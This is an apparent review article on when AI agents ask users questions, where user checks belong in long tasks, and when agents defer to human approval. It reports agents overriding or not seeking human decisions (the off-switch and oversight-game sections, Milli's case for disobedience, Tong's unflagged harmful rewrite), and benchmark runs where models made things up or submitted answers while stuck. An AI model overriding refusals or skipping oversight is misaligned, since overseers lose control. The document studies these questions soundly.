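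Reasoning for longer may not help a model work out when a question is worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary agent at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions above the "low" setting. Other small models showed a similar trend. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it has understood the question.

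Asking less sometimes worked well in this test. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. The model's direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. A written answer can cover several meanings at once, but an agent can't sensibly buy tickets for both weeks.

### Can the agent know these numbers?

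In practice, an agent has to estimate p, L and c to apply the rule. Its estimate of p comes from the same model whose judgement is in doubt. If the agent has read only the earlier calendar entry, it may put p at nearly 1, which makes (1 − p)L close to zero even if the ticket is expensive. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where the stakes were higher.

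High stakes also require very precise confidence estimates. The ticket purchase required 99.8% confidence, so the model would have to distinguish 99.7% from 99.9%, which is a lot to expect of a language model asked to state its confidence as a number. For such actions, a developer may do better to skip the estimate and have the harness ask the user every time.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. The study adapted the method of Dong and colleagues to customer-service and shopping tasks and compared it with a plain limit of one to three questions per task. Agents that estimated each question's value under the same limit asked about as often, but earned 4.6 fewer points out of 100 for the same demand on the user's attention. In an earlier run of the adapted method, the models' estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the values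 given to the same questions by a separate AI judge, which had agreed with human annotators in 90% of comparisons.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues caution that this result applies to their adaptation, not to the original method. Their version scored a question by how much it would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, even if the agent would act the same way regardless. On the London trip, it would have given credit for an answer that raised the probability of the later week from 60% to 80%, although the agent would still buy the flexible ticket. So the result is clearer evidence against models' estimates of their own uncertainty than against the rule.

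The penalty for asking a question is usually an assumption too. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification. How much a real interruption disrupts the user depends on what they are doing and, as experiments with people have found, on when it comes. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) proposed inferring this disruption from the user's activity and weighing it against the harm from delay.

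The quality of the questions also matters. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues had two annotators judge which conversation was more tiring in pairs with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the conversation whose questions the AI judge had rated less worthwhile in 73.6% of judgements. The number of words in the questions predicted their choices little better than chance. However, the annotators were reading transcripts, so the questions weren't interrupting their own work.

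A rough figure for c is often good enough. In the ticket example, asking is the better choice whether c is two minutes or fifty. When the decision depends on the exact value of c, acting and asking are about equally good, so choosing wrongly does little harm. Errors in L and p are more worrying because they can be much larger. Dong and colleagues set the stakes of their games by hand, but in ordinary work the agent has to judge how much harm a mistake would do.

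### Simulated users and real corrections

Language models played the users in both sets of tests. To check their simulator, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People and simulator agreed in 72 of 89 cases. People would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, but the researchers judged that six of those ten did conflict with the user's intended meaning. Real users may accept mistakes that the simulated user corrected, so the tests may make acting first look safer than it is.

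People's corrections can also be less helpful. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played an operator who knew facts that a planning agent lacked, such as that one vehicle must be back by ten. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, and many said only that the plan was wrong. A language model in the same role left it out of 7% of its replies. Still, the share of unworkable plans fell from about 33% to about 8% after up to two revisions. A correction gives the agent information but may take more than one round, so K should be higher.

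REVOIR remained effective when the simulated user was inattentive and answered a fifth of the questions with replies like "just go with your best guess". Neither method has yet been tested with real users.

### Questions that pay off only together

Both methods compare acting now with asking one question and then acting, which can lead to the wrong choice even when every estimate is correct.

Suppose a colleague is also going to London, and the agent has to choose between one shared flat and two hotel rooms. The flat is right if the colleague and the employee travel in the same week; otherwise the rooms are. Each of them is equally likely to go in either of two weeks. The right choice is worth 100 points more than the wrong one, and each question loses 2 points. If the agent asks about only one person's week, the chance that the trips coincide is still 50%, so the answer doesn't help it choose.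 An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore asks neither question and guesses, even though asking both would gain an expected 50 points for a loss of 4.

Tang and colleagues studied a more realistic problem, planning shared rides for two vehicles, and found that the value of a fact depended on what else the agent knew. They used an optimisation program to calculate how much worse than the best plan the agent's safest plan could be if it didn't know a given fact. Knowing that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes made no difference to an agent that otherwise knew only the records, but it made a 14% difference to one that knew all the other missing facts. Knowing one vehicle's early return time made a 35% difference on its own, but less than 1% once the agent knew the rest.

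Sometimes the agent can solve the problem with one better question, such as whether the two colleagues are travelling in the same week. Otherwise it has to plan several questions ahead, and the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each added question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave how to do this efficiently to future work.

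## Theory: where to place checks in a long task

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still click the wrong date, so in a long task the user has to check the work as well as answer questions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al.) treats this as a scheduling problem, in which the aim is to choose the steps after which the user should confirm that the work is right, so that the whole task takes the least time.

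### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first had eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. The agents filled a grocery cart with pizza ingredients for under $20, turned a photo into a Coca-Cola advertisement, booked a Manhattan hotel, copied invoices into a spreadsheet, and planned how to cook onion soup in the video game Overcooked. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In a travel task, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

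Most participants worked in the same order. They *confirmed* first, comparing the final screenshot with the result they expected. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by skimming the history and then going through it from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They *corrected* the agent by telling it how to fix that step, then waited while it *redid* the work from there. But one participant who knew Overcooked well saw soup on the wrong pad and jumped straight to the serving steps, and some people preferred to fix a nearly correct file themselves.

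### The model

After each step, the system can either execute the next step or verify, which means asking the user to check the work so far. It doesn't know whether that work is correct until the user checks. Each step has a known probability of succeeding if all earlier steps are correct. Once a step goes wrong, all later steps count as wrong too, until the user finds the error. The system must verify after the last step.

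Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let T(i, j) be the expected time from there to the end of the task, and let V(i) be the lowest T(i, j) for any choice of j. If every step takes equally long to inspect and redo, then

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms follow the order in which people worked:

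- c is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step j.
- If there was no error, she continues from step j, which takes V(j).
- If the first error was at step m, she inspects each step from i + 1 to m, at d per step.
- She then spends f telling the agent how to fix it.
- The agent redoes steps m to j, at r per step.
- She has now confirmed only the first m − 1 steps, so V(m − 1) remains.

The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop f when they compare schedules, because a step that succeeds with probability p needs (1 − p)/p corrections on average to come out right, wherever the checks are.

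A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, because a check may or may not follow each of the first 15 steps. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by working backward from the end, where V(16) = 0. It finds the best next check from step 15, then from step 14, and so on, reusing the values already calculated. This takes only 136 calculations, one for each pair of i and j. V(i) also appears on the right-hand side of its own equation, because the very next step may fail and return the user to step i, but solving for it takes one line of algebra.

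### Two steps by hand

Take a task with two steps, each with a 0.7 probability of success. Confirming takes 1 unit, inspecting a step takes 1, and redoing a step takes 1. If the user has already confirmed the first step, the remaining time is

V(1) = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + V(1))

so V(1) = 1.6 / 0.7 = 2.29. Now suppose she checks only at the end. The first step is wrong with probability 0.3, in which case she inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and she is back at the start. The first step is right and the second wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, in which case she inspects two steps and the agent redoes one.

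T = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 2.29)

This gives 0.7T = 3.01, so T = 4.30. If she also checks after the first step,

T = 1 + 0.7 × 2.29 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + T)

which gives 0.7T = 3.20, so T = 4.57. The middle check isn't worth it. The same sums with a redo time of 10 give V(1) = 6.14 and the opposite answer.

| Schedule | Redo takes 1 unit | Redo takes 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 4.30 | 15.87 |
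| Check after both steps | 4.57 | 12.29 |

The middle check keeps the agent from building a second step on a faulty first one. The two schedules are equally good when redoing a step takes about 1.6 units.

### The five-step schedule

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and set all times to 1. The best schedule checks after steps 2 and 5 and takes 7.51 time units on average. Checking after every step takes 8.96, and checking only at the end takes 9.68. The first two steps are the most likely to fail, so it helps to check them before the agent takes the other three.

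For this example, the paper gives the best next check as 2 from a start at 1, 3 from a start at 2, and 5 from a start at 3. These numbers agree with the formula if "a start at 3" means that step 3 is the next to run. On that reading, the user checks after step 2, starts again at step 3 and checks after step 5. She uses the entry for a start at 2, and so checks after step 3, only if she finds an error in step 2 at the first check.

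### What moves the checks

When errors are rare, a rough formula shows what matters. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and suppose the user checks every k steps. Confirming then takes c/k per step. An error leads to about k/2 steps of inspecting and k/2 steps of redoing, so errors take about εk(d + r)/2 per step. The total is lowest when

k ≈ √(2c / ε(d + r))

In their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues set the time to confirm at 10 seconds, to inspect a step at 3 seconds and to redo a step at 10 seconds. The best gap between checks is about four steps when each step is 91% accurate, and about twelve when each is 99% accurate, so making errors nine times rarer triples the gap. The best gap is longer if confirming takes more time, and shorter if inspecting or redoing steps does.

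Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a similar square-root rule for agents that discard all work since the previous check when a check finds an error. They tested it on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic, in which the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. As they had predicted, the best spacing was every 4, 8 or 16 steps for a check equivalent to one, four or sixteen model calls. The checker was a program that never missed an error, so the result supports the mathematics of the rule but doesn't show that it works when people do the checking.

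The rule depends on each check taking a fixed amount of time, regardless of how many steps it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time to confirm is instead strictly proportional to the number of steps under review, waiting saves no time and the best policy is to check every step. Real checks probably combine the two, because the user needs a moment to recall the task and then more time for each step she reviews.

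An appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper varies the conditions within a single 16-step task. When four steps in the middle had a success rate of 75%, compared with 90% for the steps before them and 95% for the steps after, the best schedule placed more checks among those four steps. When confirming took longer as the task went on, from 5 seconds at the first step to 12.5 seconds at the last, the later checks moved further apart.

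They also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, running each one 5,000 times with the settings of their later 48-person study, in which tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Too few checks led to long redos, and too many wasted time on confirming. The best random schedule used the same number of checks as the model's schedule and was slightly slower, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right number of checks rather than the exact steps. However, every step in a given task had the same accuracy, so there were no weak steps to single out. Evenly spaced checks would have been a tougher comparison than random ones.

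### Where the assumptions fail

The model applies only when work is clearly correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues' first study included cases where it wasn't, such as an agent that might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The user then has to decide whether she minds the choice, which is different from checking a date against a screenshot.

It also assumes that the user spots every error when she checks. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong, and a user who checks every step misses 30% of the errors but never rejects good work. Then 3.2% of the steps she accepts are wrong, by Zhao and colleagues' formula for imperfect checkers. A ten-step task would still have a 28% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 65% if nobody checked. A missed error also makes diagnosis harder, because the user will start searching from the last step she confirmed,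 and the mistake lies before it.

A user can catch more errors by checking more carefully, but this takes longer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the effort of checking as a function of the share of errors detected. In one of its examples, detecting half of the errors takes 0.625 units of effort and detecting all of them takes 1.5. The second half takes more because the obvious errors are found first, and finding the rest may require redoing the work independently. A realistic schedule would have to specify how thorough each check should be as well as where to put it.

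Users can also report errors that aren't there. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents often damaged correct work in response to these false reports. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a harness rule reduced this over-correction by about 72%. The rule blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of an error or the user confirmed a second time. In Zhou and colleagues' model, by contrast, the only harm a check can do is take up time.

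The model's assumption that errors persist holds if the agent gets the week of the London trip wrong. But if the agent forgets to request breakfast, the user can fix that at the end without redoing anything else, so early checks are less useful than the model predicts. The model also gives a corrected step the same chance of failing as before, even though the user has just explained what was wrong, so it probably overestimates the number of repeat failures.

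Finally, the model counts only time, and it treats a second of waiting for the agent as equal to a second of checking. That suits someone who watches the agent work. An employee who does other work while the agent runs loses little when it spends ten minutes redoing a hotel search, but each check interrupts her. She should choose fewer checks than the model recommends, at least for work the agent can redo.

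### Actions the agent can't redo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what happens if the user later wants something different. Some actions, such as reading a file, need no undoing, and the agent can undo others exactly. A booking with a cancellation fee is "compensable", meaning the agent can make up for it, but always at a cost. If the agent takes an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no later correction can fully satisfy her. This follows from the definitions, so a better planner or a more capable model doesn't help after the fact.

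The check therefore has to come before the action, but in Zhou and colleagues' model the user checks only steps the agent has already completed.

As the agent's estimated accuracy rises, the time-based schedule will eventually drop the check, even if the developer counts the harm from a mistake as extra redo time. But the estimate may be wrong, and even an accurate agent may need the user's permission. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

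To handle irreversible steps, the algorithm only has to place a check immediately before each one and schedule the rest of the task as usual. If the prompt for the ticket also shows the dates and the meeting they are for, the user can confirm the earlier steps at the same time, and the schedule may not need another check nearby.

Deciding which actions belong on the mandatory list is harder. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Their gate requires confirmation before any action that the agent can't undo exactly, however confident the model is. An exact undo is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a saved file can wipe out edits a colleague made in the meantime. In the paper's draft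 ratings, 172 of the tools (32%) need a check by default.

This can add up to a lot of prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have triggered 1,895. Sorting actions by reversibility made the reasons for asking clearer but didn't reduce the number of interruptions.

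### More accurate agents and longer tasks

For a task of fixed length, more accurate agents need fewer checks. In a 16-step simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or below. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

But people are likely to give better agents longer tasks. Under the square-root rule, errors must become 100 times rarer before checks can be ten times further apart. If the task also becomes ten times longer, the user does as many checks as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a compatible result from a different model, in which small errors accumulate and the work drifts from what the user intended. If the user tolerates a fixed amount of drift, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task, except in tasks where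 one high-level instruction settles many later decisions.

The number of mandatory checks depends on how many irreversible actions a task contains, so it doesn't fall as the agent becomes more accurate. An agent that almost never makes a mistake still has to buy ten tickets to book ten trips, and each purchase requires a check. Most of its remaining checks during a task would be permission prompts for actions that are nearly always right.

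## Theory: when to defer to a person who can be wrong

The calculations so far have mostly been for a user who answers correctly and spots every error. If she sometimes approves bad actions or refuses good ones, a check is worth less and can do more harm than good. It is also less clear what an agent should do when it thinks her refusal is a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot whose goal is to help someone would let her switch it off. The same reasoning applies to a permission prompt. The agent is considering an action worth U to the user, where U may be negative. It doesn't know U and has only a probability distribution over it. It can act, stop, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

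| Agent's choice | She would allow it | She would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she is a perfect judge, who knows U and allows the action only if U isn't negative. Deferring to her then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting always yields U and stopping always yields 0, so neither can beat deferring in any case, and therefore neither can beat it on average:

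E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is the smaller of the expected loss from bad actions, which the user prevents, and the expected benefit from good actions, which she lets through. The expected loss is zero if the agent is certain that the action is good, and the expected benefit is zero if it is certain that the action is bad. In both cases deferring gains nothing, because her answer can't change what the agent should do.

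An agent that is certain and right therefore gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and it does worse by deferring to anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

### What a confirmation is worth

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. A perfect reviewer would prevent the expected loss of 4, so deferring to her has an expected value of 8.

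Now suppose the reviewer approves every good action but refuses only 13.6% of bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports this catch rate from an experiment with paid testers. Deferring to her is then worth 8 − 0.864 × 4 = 4.54, so the confirmation gains 0.54 instead of 4, before subtracting the burden of asking.

In general, let q be the probability that the action is bad, L the loss if it is, and G the benefit if it is good. If the reviewer refuses a share r of bad actions and a share f of good ones, and asking costs c, then compared with acting straight away,

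gain = r × qL − f × (1 − q)G − c

The first term is proportional to the catch rate, r. The second is the value lost by refusing a fraction f of good actions, assuming that none of it is recovered. In the example, the gain is 4r − 8f − c, so a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions provides no benefit if she refuses 6.8% of good ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and disputed 10% of correct ratings. With those rates, the gain would be 0.96 − c.

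The same experts would do more harm than good if only one action in 100 were bad, because their refusals would prevent an expected loss of 0.09 but forgo an expected benefit of 0.99. If a bad action caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, consulting them would produce a gain of 3.4. Asking for confirmation of an action that is nearly always right is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer hardly ever refuses good actions or the rare mistake is very damaging.

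When an action is doubtful, the alternative to asking is to stop. If the action in the example were equally likely to be good or bad, acting would be worth −5 and stopping 0. Sending it to the reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions would be worth 5 − 0.864 × 10 = −3.64. The agent would do better to drop the action than to ask her, unless she caught at least half of the bad ones.

Real actions have more than two possible values, and people are presumably better at catching disasters than close calls. For an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain is

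σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how sharply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is the agent's expected loss if her decisions had nothing to do with the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

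Asking again might catch more errors. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a user who picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time. If each question reduces the value of the result by 1%, the agent should ask her to confirm once, and start over if her answers differ. This lowers the chance of acting on the wrong choice from 10% to about 1.2%. But the calculation assumes her errors are independent, and someone who misread the options the first time may well misread them again.

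### When the agent doubts a refusal

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small amount of human error can stop a confident agent from deferring. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking would raise this to 40.5 if Alice always answered correctly. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong, Rob does better not to ask.

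At an error rate of 2%, about 84% of her refusals would still be genuine. But a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a genuine one saves only 5.

Information never has negative value for an agent that is free to ignore it, but an agent that defers has to act on the answer. At a 2% error rate, Rob could ask Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said, which would be worth 40, but Alice would reasonably feel that he hadn't asked her.

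Rob's reasoning is sound if its beliefs about Alice are accurate. If they aren't, Rob will override her when she really does hate the hotel. Neth points out that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. Deferring was supposed to protect people from an agent that is wrong about what they want, but whether the agent defers now depends on the beliefs it started with.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

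*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should sometimes disobey. In its model, a person gives an agent a series of orders, some of them mistaken. An obedient agent carries out each order, while another agent treats the orders as evidence of what the person values and does whatever seems best given all of them.

An agent that acts on its estimate of what a person wants never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, provided its model of her is accurate, and it does better when she makes mistakes. Suppose an employee has chosen quiet hotels near the office for nine trips and then picks a noisy one across town. An agent that has learned her habits may treat the choice as a possible misclick, while an obedient agent books the noisy hotel. In simulations, the first kind of agent gained a larger advantage over the obedient one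 as it learned, and eventually followed orders only when they were the best choice. People who made more mistakes benefited more in the end, but the agent took longer to learn what they wanted.

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the AI's advice when it would help most. He proposes that they commit in advance to following that advice.

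The agent's model may also be wrong, which weakens this argument. The employee may have chosen the noisy hotel because it has step-free access, which a colleague on this trip needs. An agent that describes hotels only by price, noise and distance can't represent that reason, so her choice looks like an error. When Milli and colleagues omitted features the person cared about from the agent's model, the agent disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm.

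They suggest that the agent obey at first while it checks how well its model explains her orders, and keep obeying if the model often fails to explain them. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience. A real agent can also ask the employee whether she meant to choose a different kind of hotel this time, an option their model leaves out.

### The Oversight Game

In the off-switch game, the person always looks at what the agent proposes. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a longer task in which the person also has to decide when to pay attention. At each step, the agent chooses to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, and at the same time the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

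In one of their scenarios, a user is hosting a party and tells an agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. Working out the guest list has an 80% chance of a mistake that loses 40 points. Asking and overseeing lose 3 points each, and the agent and the user share the same score. Leaving out the points for finishing the task, the expected scores for this step are:

| | User trusts | User oversees |
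|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −32 | −35 |
| Agent asks | −35 | −6 |

At a step with no risk, play and trust would score 0, and ask and oversee would score −6. Over the whole task, checking only the two risky steps earns about +21, compared with −32 for never checking and −18 for always checking.

The best result at the risky step is −6, but the players can get stuck at −32, where the agent never asks and the user never oversees. Neither can improve the score by changing alone, because asking is wasted effort without oversight, and so is overseeing an agent that never asks.

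Overman and Bayati prove that more autonomy for the agent doesn't harm the user under two conditions:

- There is a shared measure Φ such that when either player alone changes its behaviour, that player's expected score changes by the same amount as Φ.
- The part of the user's score that lies outside Φ doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking. They call this the "ask-burden" assumption, because it means that she doesn't benefit from questions in themselves.

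The proof is that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking at some step, Φ rises by the same amount. The user's score changes by that amount plus the change in the rest of her score, and since the second change isn't negative, she can't be worse off. Both conditions hold if the two players have the same score, but the theorem then reduces to the fact that whatever raises the common score is good for both.

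The guarantee weakens quickly when the user's and agent's interests differ. If each player's reward at each step includes a private part of up to κ points, a change that benefits the agent can leave the user up to 4κ/(1 − γ) points worse off, where γ is the weight that each step's reward carries relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, that is 400κ. Overman and Bayati tested different rewards in a grid world with patches of lava, where asking reduced only the agent's reward and overseeing reduced only the user's. The players still learned to avoid the lava completely. But the theorem's limit on the user's loss was 200 points, four times the penalty for entering lava, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

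The main experiment used 144 scenarios like the smart lock, with one copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model playing the agent and another playing the user. After training, the agent asked and the user oversaw at over 99% of risky steps and under 4% of safe ones. The two models avoided getting stuck, perhaps because both already chose to check at about 85% of risky steps when training began.

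No people took part, and the researchers assumed that oversight at a risky step always prevented the harm. If the user caught only 13.6% of mistakes in the guest list, asking and overseeing would score about −33.6, slightly worse than not checking. The check would be worthwhile only if she caught at least 19%.

### When the agent knows more than the user

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers an agent that knows its proposal is harmful but can't rely on the user to stop it. For example, a coding agent proposes to rewrite a company's login system and then finds a hidden bug that the rewrite would expose. The rewrite is worth −840 if the bug exists and +430 if it doesn't. The chief executive isn't technical and knows only that there is a 30% chance of such a bug. Her expected value for the rewrite is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,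 so she would approve it. Asking her reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the agent doesn't ask, and the rewrite goes ahead.

This doesn't happen if she knows that the agent asks only when it has found a problem. She then takes the question as a warning and stops the rewrite. An agent that asks about everything gives no such warning, so even a user who reads every prompt carefully might approve something harmful. In Tong's game, the agent can only go ahead or ask, but a real agent could describe the bug or abandon the rewrite.

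### Asking for knowledge and asking for authority

In these models, the agent asks because the user's answer may lead to a better result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent could learn what the user wants in another way, it might prefer to disable the off switch, find out and decide for itself. Looking elsewhere is often sensible when an agent only lacks knowledge, but if it lacks permission, correctly guessing that the user would agree isn't enough.

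One action can raise both problems. Anthropic gives the example of a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's safety check blocks this because the user may have meant another job and because the job may belong to someone else. The user can resolve the first problem by confirming which job she meant, but if that job belongs to a colleague, the agent also needs the colleague's permission.

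If an agent asks the user to confirm actions only so that she can catch mistakes, and she misses most of them, a developer can reasonably replace her with a more accurate automated reviewer. But that reviewer can't agree to spend her money, so if she approves purchases without reading the prompts, the developer should make the prompts clearer or let her set a spending limit in advance.

The agent should also respect her refusal even when it rests on a mistake. Suppose she turns down a good hotel because she misread the price. The agent can point out the mistake and ask again, but it shouldn't book the hotel because she would have agreed if she had read the price correctly.

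The ask-burden assumption leaves out users who want to make certain decisions themselves, even if the agent would choose equally well. An agent trained on a score that omits this preference could raise its score by acting alone, while the user lost control over something she cared about. Developers can prevent this by having the harness hold those actions until she approves. If they instead added points for asking her, they would have to decide how many, and a large enough expected benefit from acting alone would still outweigh them.

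## Tests of models: do agents notice what they need to ask, and in time?

An agent can respect every refusal and still do the wrong thing because it didn't notice that it needed to ask something, like the agent that read only the earlier calendar entry. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents miss such questions, which kinds they miss, and whether they ask early enough to be useful.

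### How the tests work

In most of the tests, researchers take a task that agents can already do, such as fixing a bug or querying a database, and delete or blur a detail the agent needs. They give the agent a tool for asking questions, and a language model that has the missing detail plays the user. They then compare the results with those from the original task. For the London trip, they would remove the week of 15 March from the request. An agent that books the right trip from the original request but not from the altered one can do the task but has failed to get the missing information.

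Deleting a detail doesn't always create a real gap, because the agent may be able to work it out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, therefore ran agents several times on each altered task before using it. They called a gap critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the attempts ended differently, and benign if the agent filled it correctly every time. They discarded alterations that merely produced a different task, such as changing a request for users aged 18 to 34 into one for all users. Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 had critical gaps, 54 divergent and 15 benign, though the researchers had favoured details that looked important. The final collection has 285 tasks, drawn from office work in a simulated company, coding, and short tasks that use several online tools.

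### Gaps that surface during the work

HiL-Bench, a test from the data company Scale AI, makes the gaps harder to spot. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps in 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks, usually three to five in each. One database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another calls for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. The researchers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

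Most of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but just 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks questions only at the start would miss most of these gaps.

To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues use two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

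Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and finds four of the gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

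| Model | Database, full information | Database, has to ask | Coding, full information | Coding, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops make the agents seem to miss more gaps than they did, because missing even one gap fails the whole task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others. It would find all four gaps in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks was close to that. Its drop from 90.7% to 39.3% is therefore about what to expect from an agent that notices most gaps but not all.

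The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task. More than half of those questions targeted missing information, but the models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" even though it had documentation stating that the column did not exist in the database. More reasoning may not fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them targeted missing information, and the rest were often too broad.

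*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same research, describes 20 "alignment failures", runs in which Claude pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In 9 of them (45%), Claude recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, but it had nobody to ask in these runs, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. When Claude had the question tool, the count was 8 of 20, which suggests that noticing a problem and asking about it are separate skills. Elfeki and colleagues think models lack training in asking rather than ability, and a smaller model they trained on such tasks improved.

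Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, showed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 solving 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both kinds of task in the paper, so the two sets of scores don't match exactly. Still, the best models on the leaderboard solved about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that gain may come from training on similar tasks, since Scale has published 200 of the 300. The pass rate also doesn't show how many needless questions a model asked.

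### Asking in time

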